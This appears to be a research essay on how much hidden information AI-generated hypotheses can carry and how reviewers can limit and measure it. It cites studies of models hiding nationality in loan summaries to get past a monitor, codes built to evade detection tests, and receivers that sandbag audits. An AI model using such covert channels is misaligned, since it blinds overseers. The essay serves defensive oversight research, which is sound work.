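The fixed rules left two assumptions of the lake hypothesis unsettled, enough to carry 2 bits. A reviewer can remove both bits by tossing a fair coin for each assumption, stating it on heads and omitting it on tails. If Z is the published pair of choices and M is the secret, then

I(M;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|M) = 2 − 2 = 0

Knowing the secret doesn't help anyone predict the coins, so seeing the coins reveals nothing about the secret.

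The reviewer can also make larger choices at random. If the reviewer draws three lakes at random from the public register, all 1,140 sets are equally likely and the names carry zero bits. A random draw is also more representative than the rule of choosing the lakes with the longest records, though it can still miss the most instructive lake.

The generator must not be able to predict the coin toss. If heads selects the first option in the generator's list, a generator that knew the toss in advance could control the result by ordering the list. Allowing resubmission would also leak information. If the generator could withdraw a hypothesis after an unfavorable toss and resubmit it for one more, it would get its intended result three times in four, and the choice would carry 0.19 bits. The reviewer should therefore treat each submission as final before making the draw.

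### A warden who adds randomness

Cryptographers have used trusted randomness to counter hidden messages like those in Simmons's prisoners' problem. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature*, considered arms treaties that let each country keep observation posts on the other's territory. The posts would send authenticated messages home, and the host country would worry that the authentication digits concealed intelligence gathered by spying. Desmedt proposed an "active warden" who reads the messages and also helps produce the digits.

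In the signature scheme, the sender first chooses a number and gives the warden a commitment to it, an encrypted copy that the sender cannot later pass off as a different number. The warden then draws a random number and sends it to the sender, who must use the product of the two numbers in the signature. The warden checks that the sender has done so before passing the signature on. Multiplying by the warden's number makes the product random whatever number the sender chose, and the sender cannot steer the result because their number was fixed before the warden's draw.

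The warden cannot sign messages for the sender, so the two sides only need to trust him not to help set up a hidden channel. *Provably Secure and Subliminal-Free Variant of Schnorr Signature* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2013) later gave a warden a similar role in another signature scheme.

Desmedt acknowledged that the sender can still leak some information. The sender can deliberately fail a check and make the warden halt the exchange, which sends one bit. Desmedt does not call this bit subliminal because the warden notices it. The sender can also hide information in the public key, but the key stays the same across messages, so it does not provide a new channel each time.

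Any random number works equally well in a digital signature, but two versions of a hypothesis may differ in value, so a random choice could discard the better one. Random selection is therefore best for choices where the reviewer would be content with either result.

### Sampling hypotheses in proportion to their probability

Another approach is to train the generator itself to choose at random, with probabilities that do not depend on any secret. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, learn to produce objects with probabilities proportional to a positive score. If the score is a hypothesis's posterior probability, the generator should propose more probable hypotheses more often.

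*Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains the method as a flow of probability. The model builds each object in steps, along a network of paths that lead from an empty start through partial objects to finished ones. Training aims to make the flow into each partial object equal the flow out of it, and the flow into each finished object equal its score. If three rival explanations have scores of 6, 3 and 1, a perfectly trained model proposes them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The scores do not have to add up to 1, so the model can use the prior probability multiplied by the likelihood as a hypothesis's score without first calculating a total over all hypotheses.

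Output sampled this way can still be unpredictable. In the earlier example of eight assumptions, each 99% probable given the core claim, the 256 versions had nearly equal probabilities. A GFlowNet that used those probabilities as scores would state each assumption 49.7% of the time, so the text would have nearly 8 bits of entropy. It would still carry no information about the secret, provided that the probabilities were the same for every secret and the generator could not control the random draws.

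The first condition fails if the secret is itself evidence. A patient's record may legitimately change which explanation of a disease the generator rates most probable, and even a perfect sampler would then reveal something about the record. To prevent this, the scores have to come from a posterior computed without the record.

Scientist AI's generator already samples its statements, but Bengio and colleagues do not say how often each relevant statement should appear. Sampling in proportion to a posterior would therefore be an additional requirement.

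### How much can an imperfect sampler leak?

A real sampler will only approximate its target. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a distribution P is from another distribution R:

D(P‖R) = Σ P(z) log₂ [P(z) / R(z)]

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Let R be the reference distribution, the probabilities with which an honest generator would produce each hypothesis, and let P(z|m) be the probability that the actual generator writes *z* when the secret is *m*. The ratio P(z|m)/R(z) is the product of P(z|m)/P(z) and P(z)/R(z). Taking logarithms and averaging over secrets and hypotheses gives

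Σ p(m) D(P(Z|m)‖R) = I(M;Z) + D(P(Z)‖R)

The last term is never negative, so the mutual information is at most the average on the left. An average cannot exceed its largest member, and therefore

I(M;Z) ≤ max D(P(Z|m)‖R), taken over all secrets *m*

If no secret makes any hypothesis more than twice as likely as it is under R, every logarithm in the divergence is at most log₂ 2 = 1, so each hypothesis leaks at most 1 bit. If the factor is at most 1.1 instead of 2, the limit is about 0.14 bits.

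The true leak may be well below the limit. Suppose an honest generator mentions sewage half the time, while a tampered one mentions it 75% of the time for one value of a secret bit and 25% of the time for the other. The largest ratio of tampered to honest probability is 1.5, so the limit is 0.58 bits. The divergence is 0.19 bits for either value, and if the two values are equally likely, the mutual information is also 0.19 bits.

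A limit on the ratio also protects against a single guess. The chance of guessing the secret from the text is

V(M|Z) = Σ max p(m) P(z|m) ≤ Σ max p(m) 2R(z) = 2V(M)

where each sum runs over the hypotheses and each maximum over the secrets. A ratio of at most 2 therefore means that reading the hypothesis can at most double the chance of a correct guess. A limit on the average divergence gives no such guarantee, because it allows rare but complete disclosures.

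The derivation does not rely on R being honest. Any fixed distribution that does not depend on the secret works, although a poor choice makes the limit looser. A badly trained sampler therefore does not necessarily leak. If it favours the phosphorus explanation too strongly, but equally for every secret, its answers are biased but carry zero bits about the secret.

### What the training loss reveals

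During training, developers can measure how badly the flows fail to balance. Hu and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting sampling error:

D(P‖R) + D(R‖P) ≤ *c* √(2*kL*)

P is the model's distribution, and R is proportional to the scores. *L* is the average training loss, based on the squared logarithm of the mismatch between flows that should be equal. *c* depends on how the model's paths differ from the ideal ones, and is at most 2 when the loss compares complete paths. *k* measures how well the training samples cover the places where the two disagree. With *c* = 2, *k* = 10 and a loss of 0.0001, the limit is about 0.13 bits. A loss 100 times as large raises the limit to 1.3 bits.

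This improves on bounds that depend on the worst error along any path, which *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) describes as often impractical for measuring how close a model is to its target. However, the new limit depends on coverage. If training never visits a place where the model misbehaves, *k* is infinite and the limit is useless. A generator that sends a message only after reading one particular patient's record could have a tiny loss on every other record. To limit the leak, developers would need the result to hold separately for each possible secret, and a low average loss does not establish that.

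More training also has limits. Hu and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, quadrupling the number of training steps roughly halves the part of the limit on the error that training can remove. Some error may remain because the network cannot represent the target exactly, and this error is not visible in the training signal.

### Cachin's criterion for undetectable messages

The same divergence appears in a standard definition of undetectable steganography, which Christian Cachin proposed in 1998. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) summarises it. Let R be the distribution of ordinary texts and S the distribution of texts with hidden messages. The hiding method is ε-secure against an observer who only reads if

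D(R‖S) < ε

If the divergence is zero, the method is perfectly secure, because texts with and without hidden messages have exactly the same distribution.

A small ε makes hidden messages hard to detect. An observer who never accuses an innocent writer must miss at least a fraction 2^(−ε) of the texts with hidden messages, which is 93% when ε = 0.1. Over 100 independent texts, the divergences can total as much as 10, which lowers the minimum miss rate to about one in 1,000. Repeated use can therefore expose a method that is nearly undetectable in a single text.

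*Perfectly Secure Steganography* also describes a weaker criterion, due to Cachin, which requires only that the divergence per symbol approach zero as the text grows. The total divergence can still grow without limit. For example, a total divergence of 100 bits over 10,000 symbols is 0.01 bits per symbol.

A text can meet Cachin's criterion and still carry hidden information. Suppose honest authors independently state each of eight assumptions half the time, and a generator encodes eight random secret bits by stating or omitting each assumption. Its texts have the same distribution as honest ones, so D(R‖S) is zero, yet each text carries 8 bits. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) shows more generally that, under perfect security, the hidden information can be as large as the entropy of the ordinary source.

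Cachin's criterion compares the average output with R, while the bound on leakage compares the output for each secret with R. In the example, a given secret always produces the same text, which has a probability of 1 in 256 under R. The divergence is therefore 8 bits, and the bound correctly allows an 8-bit leak.

The comparison must also account for what the receiver knows. If the receiver has a private list of coin tosses, as in the die example, P(Z|m) can equal R for anyone without the list. The reviewer must then calculate the divergence for each combination of secret and possible list.

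### When nobody knows the reference distribution

Both uses of the divergence depend on R, which is usually unknown. According to *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008), Cachin's own protocol relied on knowing the distribution of ordinary texts. Nobody knows how often an honest generator would mention sewage or choose a particular set of three lakes. Published papers are a poor reference because they reflect the habits of human authors, who may prefer lakes near their universities. The generator's past output is also a poor reference, because if the generator has always hidden messages, output with hidden messages will look normal.

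The posterior is an attractive reference because its theoretical definition does not depend on anyone's habits. But Bengio and colleagues call it an "idealized intractable target", which the estimator can only approximate. The posterior also gives the probability that a statement is true, which does not determine how often a good author would include it.

This is a serious obstacle to detecting hidden messages, because a wrong reference can make a generator that hides nothing appear to be sending them. It matters less for limiting leakage, because the reviewer can choose any fixed R. The reviewer still needs the generator's probabilities for each secret, and the lake hypothesis has 350 billion versions, too many to check one by one through sampling.

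### Flipping assumptions

A reviewer can let the generator choose and then add random errors. Suppose a program flips an assumption with probability *p*, omitting it if the generator stated it and stating it if the generator left it out. The capacity of that assumption is

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With *p* = 0.1, one assumption carries 0.53 bits, and the two unsettled assumptions together carry 1.06.

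| Chance of a flip | Bits per assumption | Bits for two | Chance that both choices survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 1.84 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 64% |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 25% |

For a single guess, the min-entropy leakage is higher: 0.85 bits per assumption when *p* = 0.1.

Flipping an assumption can make a hypothesis false. If the program inserts "rainfall was average" when the weather records contradict it, the hypothesis contains a false claim. If it drops the assumption about lake-bed mud, the hypothesis may wrongly predict that the lakes will soon clear. If the program were applied to all eight assumptions with *p* = 0.1, it would alter 57% of hypotheses, far more than the one in six that aggressive paraphrasing damaged in the loan experiment.

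When either choice of an assumption is acceptable, picking one with a fair coin is better than flipping the generator's choice only some of the time, because it does no more harm and removes the whole bit. Partial noise makes sense only when the generator's choice is worth keeping most of the time and the reviewer can tolerate an occasional mistake.

Telling the reader which assumptions the program randomized reduces the harm from the noise but increases the leak. Flipping an assumption one time in ten has the same effect as replacing it with a fair coin toss one time in five. If the program labels each replacement, both the reader and the receiver know which assumptions to disregard. The receiver then gets a full bit from each of the other four in five, so the capacity rises from 0.53 to 0.8 bits per assumption.

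### Blurring numbers and names

For a number with added Gaussian noise, Shannon's formula gives

C = ½ log₂ (1 + P/N)

P is the largest average squared deviation that the generator may use as a signal, and N is the variance of the noise. In the lake example, the standard error with 100 measurements is 0.05. A generator that stays within two standard errors of the estimate deviates by at most 0.1, so P is at most 0.01. If the reviewer adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, N is 0.0025, and the rate can carry at most ½ log₂ 5, or 1.16 bits, instead of 11.

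The added noise is as large as the measurement error, so the total standard error grows from 0.05 to about 0.07. For an honest reader, this is like losing half of the 100 measurements. Doubling the noise would cut the limit to 0.5 bits but raise the standard error to 0.11, which is like keeping only 20 measurements.

Rounding limits the leak without adding random errors. It reduced the same choice of rates to three values, or 1.58 bits, and the reader knows the largest possible rounding error. But near a rounding boundary, a generator can change the published figure from 0.2 to 0.3 by moving its own from 0.249 to 0.251. Adding noise before rounding makes such small changes unreliable as signals, and rounding the noisy figure cannot increase the leak. Neither noise nor rounding is needed if the reviewer calculates the rate directly.

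Coarsening can also reduce the information carried by names. Instead of naming its three lakes, the hypothesis could give only how many are small, medium or large. If the region has at least three lakes of each size, there are ten possible combinations, so the choice carries at most 3.3 bits instead of 10.2. But readers could then no longer look up the lakes and check the evidence. Drawing the names at random removes all 10.2 bits while still letting readers check them.

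### A game between a hider and an editor

How much noise an editor can add depends on how much change in meaning the reader will accept. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication* (Huo and Xiang, 2026) includes this trade-off in a mathematical game. A hider alters the meaning of innocent content to carry a message, and a fixed random process chooses the wording. An editor then changes the text, and the receiver works out its meaning and tries to recover the message.

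Four limits govern the game: how much the hider may change the wording and the meaning of the original, and how much the editor may change the wording and the meaning of what the hider sends. Let S be the original meaning, Y the meaning that reaches the receiver, and K anything the hider and receiver share in advance. U is an auxiliary variable through which the hider encodes the message. If the hider uses strategy Q and the editor uses strategy A, the payoff to the hider is

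J(Q,A) = I(U;Y|K) − I(U;S|K)

The first term is the information that gets through to the receiver, and the second is the price of fitting the message to the original content. The hider chooses Q first, and the editor then chooses the A that does the most damage. The capacity is therefore

C = max min J(Q,A), with the maximum over Q and the minimum over A

Huo and Xiang prove that the hider can reliably send information at any rate below the capacity C, but not above it. Relaxing the hider's limits never lowers C, and relaxing the editor's limits never raises it.

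They also ask whether hiding in meanings allows more information than the classical version of the game, where every distinct wording counts. Their main inequality comes from bounds on mutual information. If T₁ and T₂ are texts and C₁ and C₂ are their meaning classes, then

H(C₁) + H(C₂) − H(T₁,T₂) ≤ I(C₁;C₂) ≤ H(T₁) + H(T₂) − H(C₁,C₂)

This holds because a text's class never has more entropy than the text itself. Using the lower bound for the first term of J and the upper bound for the second gives a low estimate of the capacity. Swapping them gives a high estimate:

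low estimate ≤ meaning-level capacity ≤ high estimate

If the hider and editor can use the same strategies, the classical capacity lies between the same two estimates. Neither capacity is always larger than the other.

A two-symbol example shows how much the editor's limits matter. Each symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability and has its own meaning, and the receiver knows the original sequence. If the hider may change a fraction *a* of the symbols and the editor a fraction *b*, the capacity per symbol is

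C = H(a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)) − H(b)

When the sender and the editor may each change 10% of the symbols, the capacity is 0.211 bits. It rises to 0.298 bits if a cap on changes to the meaning limits the editor to 5%, and to 0.469 bits if the editor may not change the meaning at all, as in faithful paraphrasing. An editor who may change half the symbols can reduce the capacity to zero.

Merging meanings can also reduce the capacity. Huo and Xiang approximate a source with three symbols, two of which have the same meaning. With the editor held to 5%, merging lowers the capacity from 0.298 bits to between 0.187 and 0.266 bits, depending on how common each symbol is. They found no general formula for the exact capacity after merging.

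The editor in the game responds to the hider's strategy, whereas an ordinary paraphraser is not told what to look for. *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) found that an editor told which pattern to flatten removes far more hidden information than an ordinary paraphraser does, though not all of it. A list of the free choices in the lake hypothesis would give an editor similar guidance.

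The game fits a long series of standardised hypotheses better than a single one. If a generator can freely state or omit each assumption, *a* is ½, and an editor who flips 10% of assumptions leaves 0.53 bits per assumption, which matches the noise formula. But the theorem assumes a long sequence of independent symbols, and one hypothesis has only a few choices, which often constrain one another. Its limits on change are averages, so they allow an occasional edit that ruins a theory. The model also assumes that everyone agrees in advance on which texts mean the same thing, and that there is an original text to alter. A hypothesis generator usually writes from scratch, so the nearest equivalent is the hypothesis an honest generator would have written.

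## How can hidden information be measured?

One purpose of testing a generator is to find a leak, which takes only one successful receiver. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have a certain diagnosis or not, and someone can tell which from the lake hypothesis 95% of the time. The hypothesis then carries at least 0.71 bits of information about the diagnosis, and another receiver might recover more.

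Certifying that a leak is absent, or smaller than some number of bits, requires an upper bound that holds for every possible receiver. If one receiver finds no message, another who knows the right code may still find one. Experiments mostly give lower bounds, but the count of acceptable versions is an upper bound. It limits how much a generator could send but doesn't show whether it sends anything.

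### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues measure hidden information by how much it helps the receiver compared with the Sentinel, the equally capable reader who does not know the code. An auditor gives both readers the same task, such as guessing the diagnosis, and scores them with and without the text. The improvement is the text's usable information for that reader. Let Y be the correct answer, X the background that both readers receive, Z the text, and U the best average score that a reader can achieve. For the receiver,

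I_rec = U_rec(Y | X, Z) − U_rec(Y | X)

I_sen is the same quantity for the Sentinel. The steganographic gap is the difference between them, and the normalised gap expresses it as a share of the receiver's improvement:

Δ = I_rec − I_sen

normalised Δ = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

Suppose both readers guess the diagnosis correctly 50% of the time without the hypothesis. With it, the receiver scores 90% and the Sentinel 60%. The usable information is 40 percentage points for the receiver and 10 for the Sentinel, so the gap is 30 points. The normalised gap is 0.75, which means the Sentinel misses three quarters of the receiver's benefit. A gap of zero means both readers benefit equally, and a negative gap means the Sentinel benefits more.

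Usable information, unlike mutual information, depends on the reader's ability. If somebody translated the hypothesis into a language that neither reader knew, its mutual information with the diagnosis would stay the same, but its usable information would be zero. The gap also depends on how useful the hidden information is for the task. A single bit can produce a large gap if it settles the task, and irrelevant bits produce no gap however many there are.

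An auditor can calculate the gap without knowing how honest hypotheses are distributed. The gap can even reveal a code that leaves that distribution unchanged, because a receiver who can decode the hidden bits will do better than the Sentinel on a task that depends on them. However, the auditor needs the receiver, or a good substitute, and must be able to show both readers the same text in a controlled setting. If the substitute knows only part of the code, the auditor will underestimate the gap.

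### Coin flips and loan summaries

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on several codes, including some they had taught to models. In one task, a language model follows a coin through up to eight flips, writes out its reasoning, and reports whether the coin ends on heads or tails. They trained one version of the model to write normally, a second to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and a third to write either "Sun" or "East" for heads and either "Moon" or "West" for tails. Each version then had to answer immediately from reasoning that it or another version had written.

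| Receiver's code | Sentinel's code | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four words | None | 0.92 |
| Two words | None | 0.70 |
| Four words | Two words | 0.29 |

When the same model played both parts, the gap was close to zero. The gap was 0.70 in one case and 0.29 in another, though the Sentinel lacked two code words in both, so the number of unknown words does not predict the gap. A Sentinel that already understood "Sun" and "Moon" could apparently work out much of the rest. Its accuracy rose by 37 points when it saw the reasoning, while the receiver's rose by 52.

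The gap also shrank when Anwar and colleagues had the Sentinel reason for longer about the two-word code, because it then decoded the messages more often. However, these codes are easy to notice. A reader who finds "Sun" where "heads" belongs can guess what it means, but would have no such clue in a list of three suitable lakes.

The two semantic channels in the loan summaries survived paraphrasing and are closer to what a hypothesis could carry. For these channels, Anwar and colleagues trained a Sentinel on 1,500 ordinary summaries. It was correct on 68% of ordinary cases, close to the limit of about 70% for a reader who cannot tell the applicant's nationality. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

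| What carried the signal | Original | Mild rewrite | Aggressive rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks the summary raised | 48 | 47 | 42 |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 28 | 29 | 30 |

Aggressive rewriting reduced the gap to 13 points or less for all four wording-level channels and made it negative for two of them. The gap therefore distinguished the channels that survived the rewriting from those that did not.

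The size of a gap is harder to interpret. The 48-point gap arose partly because some summaries raised invented risks, which misled the Sentinel but not the receiver. An unfamiliar style can also widen a gap. Summaries with a code in their headings were longer and more hedged than those the Sentinel was trained on, and it scored only 48% on them. When it rewrote each summary in its own style before deciding, its score rose to 65%. The gap for this channel had been larger than for the others mostly because of the style rather than the code.

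### A code that nobody planted

Anwar and colleagues adapted the loan task from an experiment in which a model developed its own code. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same two steps, a summary and then a decision, and the same kind of biased data. A second model penalized each summary that mentioned or hinted at nationality. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. The applicant's finances alone gave the correct decision 70% of the time, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

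The researchers trained the model with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the reward for a good decision also reinforces whatever the model wrote in the summary. The model's score rose well above 0.4, while its average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of a possible 1. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones. Sometimes it made an English applicant look worse by stressing that the application included no credit history, although none of the applications included one.

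To check that nationality was the cause, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application and kept the same decision as the correct one. The model's reward fell sharply. They also trained a model with their own method, MONA, which rewards each step separately, so the summary earns no credit for the later decision. That model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made almost no difference.

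A mistake in one experiment suggests that the penalty did not cause the concealment. The researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still left it out and conveyed it through tone. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training, and that this tendency shaped what it learned. A generator might likewise develop a code without any pressure to hide one, because it earns more reward when its choices help a later step.

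The code also changed during training. Farquhar and colleagues gave the summaries to an untrained copy of the model and compared its decisions with the trained model's. Early on, the trained model had little advantage, so it was using an open code, a favourable or unfavourable tone that any similar model would respond to. Its advantage then grew to about half of its own reward. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that it had moved to a more private code, which the untrained copy could not read as well.

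The figure of one half alone is not evidence of a private code, because the MONA model had about the same advantage with neutral summaries. It had that advantage because it had learned to judge loans and the untrained copy had not. The growth during training is better evidence, because the later code helped the trained model work out nationality from the summaries but made the untrained copy's decisions worse.

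### When anyone can read the code

An open code can leak information without producing a steganographic gap. Anwar and colleagues trained another model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the trained model reached about 90% accuracy on the loan decisions. Their Sentinel was the same model before this training. Given the summary and the application with the nationality removed, both readers made about 88% of decisions correctly. The Sentinel had done worse without the summary, so it gained about twice as much as the other reader, and the normalised gap was −1.

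When Anwar and colleagues asked the two readers for the applicant's nationality instead of a decision, neither did better than guessing, so the gap was again zero, even though the tone of the summary depended on nationality. The readers could respond to the tone without connecting it to nationality. Anwar and colleagues believe that their model had reached only the open stage that Farquhar and colleagues saw early in training.

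The gap therefore measures how private a code is. If anybody could infer a patient's diagnosis from the lake hypothesis, the gap would be zero, but the hypothesis would still expose the patient. An auditor who wants to limit leaks should also check I_sen, the Sentinel's own improvement, because a hypothesis about lakes shouldn't help any reader guess a diagnosis.

### What else the gap can miss

The auditor has to choose the right task. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues scrambled the letters in a model's reasoning but left the numbers alone. The Sentinel could still work out the answers to mathematics problems, so the gap on that task was near zero. The gap was large on a second task, which was to detect whether the reasoning mentioned being evaluated. Likewise, an auditor who tests for hidden information about a patient's diagnosis could miss a code for the patient's address.

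Adding tasks to the list never increases the number of messages that go undetected, and usually reduces it, but no finite list can be complete. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list, a generator and receiver with a shared key can use a code that gives a zero gap on every task in the list and a positive gap on some other task.

A message may also depend on information that is missing from the test. Suppose the generator uses a coin toss to decide when to mention sewage. After heads, it mentions sewage only if the patient doesn't have the diagnosis, and after tails, only if the patient does. A receiver that doesn't know the toss learns nothing about the diagnosis, so the gap is zero. If the receiver learns the toss after the test, it can recover the diagnosis exactly. A receiver could also understand the message at once but not act on it until the test is over.

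A receiver that knows about the test could underperform on purpose. It would have to match the Sentinel's score, because ignoring the text would look suspicious. Anwar and colleagues suggest using several Sentinels, or hiding the Sentinel's identity, so that the receiver doesn't know what score to aim for. They note that current models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them, which makes deliberate underperformance more of a concern.

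A weak Sentinel causes the opposite error, a gap without a hidden message. Suppose the text is an honest but noisy measurement of a yes-or-no fact. A receiver that applies a sensible threshold is right 69% of the time, while a Sentinel that always gives the same answer is right 50%. The gap is 19 points, although nobody has hidden anything. If a stronger Sentinel closes the gap, the original was probably just less capable than the receiver.

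### Retraining on paraphrases

AI developers have used a different test on scratchpads, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The test checks whether a scratchpad helps the model only through its plain meaning or also through a hidden code. In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, Roger (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 correct scratchpads for mathematics problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He then trained one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the model relied on a code in the wording, the copy trained on paraphrases should do worse.

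The two copies were almost equally accurate on a standard set of mathematics problems. A weaker model did poorly with empty scratchpads and with scratchpads that only counted to 3,000, so the content of the reasoning mattered and extra room to compute was not enough.

In a discussion of the results, Roger roughly bounded the effect of hidden reasoning. From reading the paraphrases, he judged that they must have disrupted at least a fifth of any hidden reasoning that relied on the wording. Hidden reasoning could then account for at most five times the difference in accuracy between the two copies, or about 7 of the more than 50 percentage points that reasoning in a scratchpad added. The bound depends on the one-fifth figure, which nobody measured.

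Anthropic repeated the procedure for Claude Opus 4.6 and published the result in February 2026 in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety. A newer paraphraser copied less of the original text, and the two retrained models again performed very similarly. Anthropic concluded that humans can probably understand most of the information the model uses in its scratchpads on mathematics tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. *Section 4b*, an online summary of the model's alignment tests, reports an accuracy of about 86% on mathematics with both kinds of scratchpad.

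If the two copies perform equally well, there may be no meaning-level code, or the code may have survived paraphrasing, so that both copies learned it. For example, if a generator used its choice of lakes as a code, the paraphrases would name the same lakes and the two copies would perform equally well. Anthropic's conclusion would still hold, because a list of lakes is easy to understand. Roger accepted that paraphrasing would not remove this kind of hidden reasoning, but guessed that current models use it as little as they use codes in the wording.

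Anwar and colleagues add that a base model may fail to learn a code from a limited number of examples, which could also make the two copies perform alike. A difference between the copies would be ambiguous too, because the paraphraser might have damaged the reasoning. The test measures only information that helps the model solve the problem, so a message about a patient, hidden in a scratchpad for another system to read, would not affect the mathematics scores.

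### Changing what the generator knows

A more direct test is to change what the generator knows, keep the question the same, and check whether its choices change. Farquhar and colleagues did this by swapping nationalities, but they measured the effect on the final decision, not on the summary.

For the lake hypothesis, a reviewer could give the generator one patient's record in 100 runs and another patient's in 100 more, and ask in every run why the lakes turn green. The records have nothing to do with lakes, so a generator that leaks nothing about them should make the same choices equally often with both. Suppose it mentions sewage in 70 runs with the first record and 30 with the second. Chance would produce a difference that large less than once in a million times. If the two records are equally likely and these rates are accurate, whether a run mentions sewage reveals an average of about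 0.12 bits about which record the generator was given.

This dependence test needs no receiver, Sentinel or reference distribution, and it can find both open and private codes. It is less suitable when the record is relevant to the question. If the generator is explaining a disease, for example, a patient's record may give it a good reason to choose differently, and the reviewer would have to separate that effect from a leak.

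The reviewer should ask the same question many times, because a generator could reverse its code for half of all questions, following a rule it shares with the receiver. If the reviewer asked each question once and combined the results, the generator would appear to mention each assumption equally often with both records. Repeating one question reveals the difference. The test still fails if the generator and receiver share a fresh coin toss for each run, because the reversals then cancel out even for a single question. The reviewer would have to control the generator's source of randomness to prevent this.

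A generator could also hide the message in a combination of choices. With one record it might state both or neither of two assumptions, and with the other exactly one. Each assumption would still appear half the time with either record, so the reviewer would have to check the two together. Eight assumptions form 28 pairs, and if the reviewer tested each pair at the usual 5% level, one or two would look suspicious by chance.

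Another option is to train a classifier to guess from the whole hypothesis which of two records the generator had read, and then test it on new hypotheses. If the classifier were right 80% of the time in a long test, the hypothesis would carry at least 0.28 bits about which record it was. If it did no better than chance, a better classifier might still succeed.

Rare messages are the hardest to find. If only one record among 65,536 triggers a message, a random test of 1,000 records has a 1.5% chance of including it. A reviewer who could recognise every message and found none in 3,000 random records would have only 95% confidence that fewer than one record in 1,000 triggers one, which still allows up to 65 such records.

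### How large a leak can a sample prove?

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no method can establish a large leak from a small sample without further assumptions. They consider any method that takes N independent pairs, such as a patient record and the hypothesis written after reading it, and returns a lower bound on the mutual information. The bound must be correct with 99% confidence whatever the true distribution is. For N of at least 50, they prove that with a probability of at least 96% the method returns no more than

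2 ln N + 5 nats

A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. The table converts the limit into bits.

| Hypotheses sampled | Largest leak that the sample can establish |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20.5 bits |
| 1,000 | 27.1 bits |
| 10,000 | 33.8 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 47.1 bits |

If a generator used all 38.35 bits of the lake hypothesis, a reviewer would need at least 49,000 samples to prove it in this way. Proving a leak of 1,150 bits, roughly enough to encode a 200-word summary, would take about 10¹⁷² samples.

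The limit arises because large sets of possibilities look alike in a small sample. If a generator picks at random from 150 million versions, 1,000 hypotheses will all be different 99.7% of the time, and if it picks from 350 billion, they will almost certainly all be different. The reviewer cannot tell these cases apart, so a safe lower bound must allow for the smaller set, whose entropy is only about 27 bits. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so the bound cannot go much higher than that.

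The theorem applies to methods that assume nothing about the generator. A reviewer who knows how the generator makes its choices may be able to prove more. For example, if the eight assumptions are independent and each depends on a different secret bit, the reviewer can measure each leak separately and add up the results.

Upper bounds on entropy do not have the same problem. A reviewer can train a model *q* to predict the generator's hypotheses and then calculate the average of −log₂ *q*(z) over new ones. This estimates the cross-entropy, which is never less than the true entropy:

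I(M;Z) ≤ H(Z) ≤ average of −log₂ *q*(z)

Apart from sampling error, the result is a ceiling on the average leak, whatever code and receiver are used, as long as the generator behaves the same way after the test. McAllester and Stratos argue that a sample of feasible size can give a meaningful estimate of this kind even when the entropy is large. But the ceiling counts all unpredictability as a possible leak. If a generator chose each of eight assumptions by a fair coin toss, the ceiling would be at least 8 bits even though the choices carried no information about any secret.

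McAllester and Stratos therefore propose a second model that is also given the secret when it predicts the hypothesis. Its cross-entropy estimates H(Z|M), and subtracting this from the estimate of H(Z) gives an estimate of the mutual information. In their experiments, this worked better than earlier methods based on lower bounds. However, both entropy estimates are upper bounds, so their difference can be higher or lower than the true mutual information. If the estimate of H(Z) were exact and the estimate of H(Z|M) were 3 bits too high, a 3-bit leak would appear to be zero.

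## How much hidden information is too much?

Counting and testing give a number of bits, but somebody still has to decide whether that number is acceptable. No single limit suits every case, because the harm depends on what the receiver can do with the information. One bit is enough to tell a receiver to launch an attack it has already prepared. Sending an encryption key typically takes 128 bits or more, and a written plan takes hundreds or thousands.

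Noise that slows down a long message may hardly delay a short one. When a reviewer flipped each of the two unsettled assumptions in the lake hypothesis 10% of the time, the two together could carry 1.06 bits. A go-ahead signal sent through one of them would arrive correctly 90% of the time. If the signal were repeated five times, which takes three hypotheses, a receiver that went by the majority would be right 99% of the time.

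### Adding up over many hypotheses

After 100 measurements, the lake hypothesis could carry 31.0 bits. If a generator wrote 1,000 hypotheses with as much freedom, they could carry 31,000 bits, or about 3.9 kilobytes. English compresses to roughly one bit per character, so that is enough for about 5,000 words. With the fixed rules and the 10% noise, the same 1,000 hypotheses could carry 1,060 bits, or about 130 bytes, which is still enough for a paragraph.

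| Message | Bits | Hypotheses needed at 31.0 bits each | Hypotheses needed at 1.06 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person among 8 billion | 33 | 2 | about 30 |
| An encryption key | 128 | 5 | about 120 |
| A 200-word summary | about 1,150 | 38 | about 1,080 |

A thousand hypotheses is a realistic number. At 31.0 bits each, the 2,856 theories that Theorizer wrote could carry 11 kilobytes.

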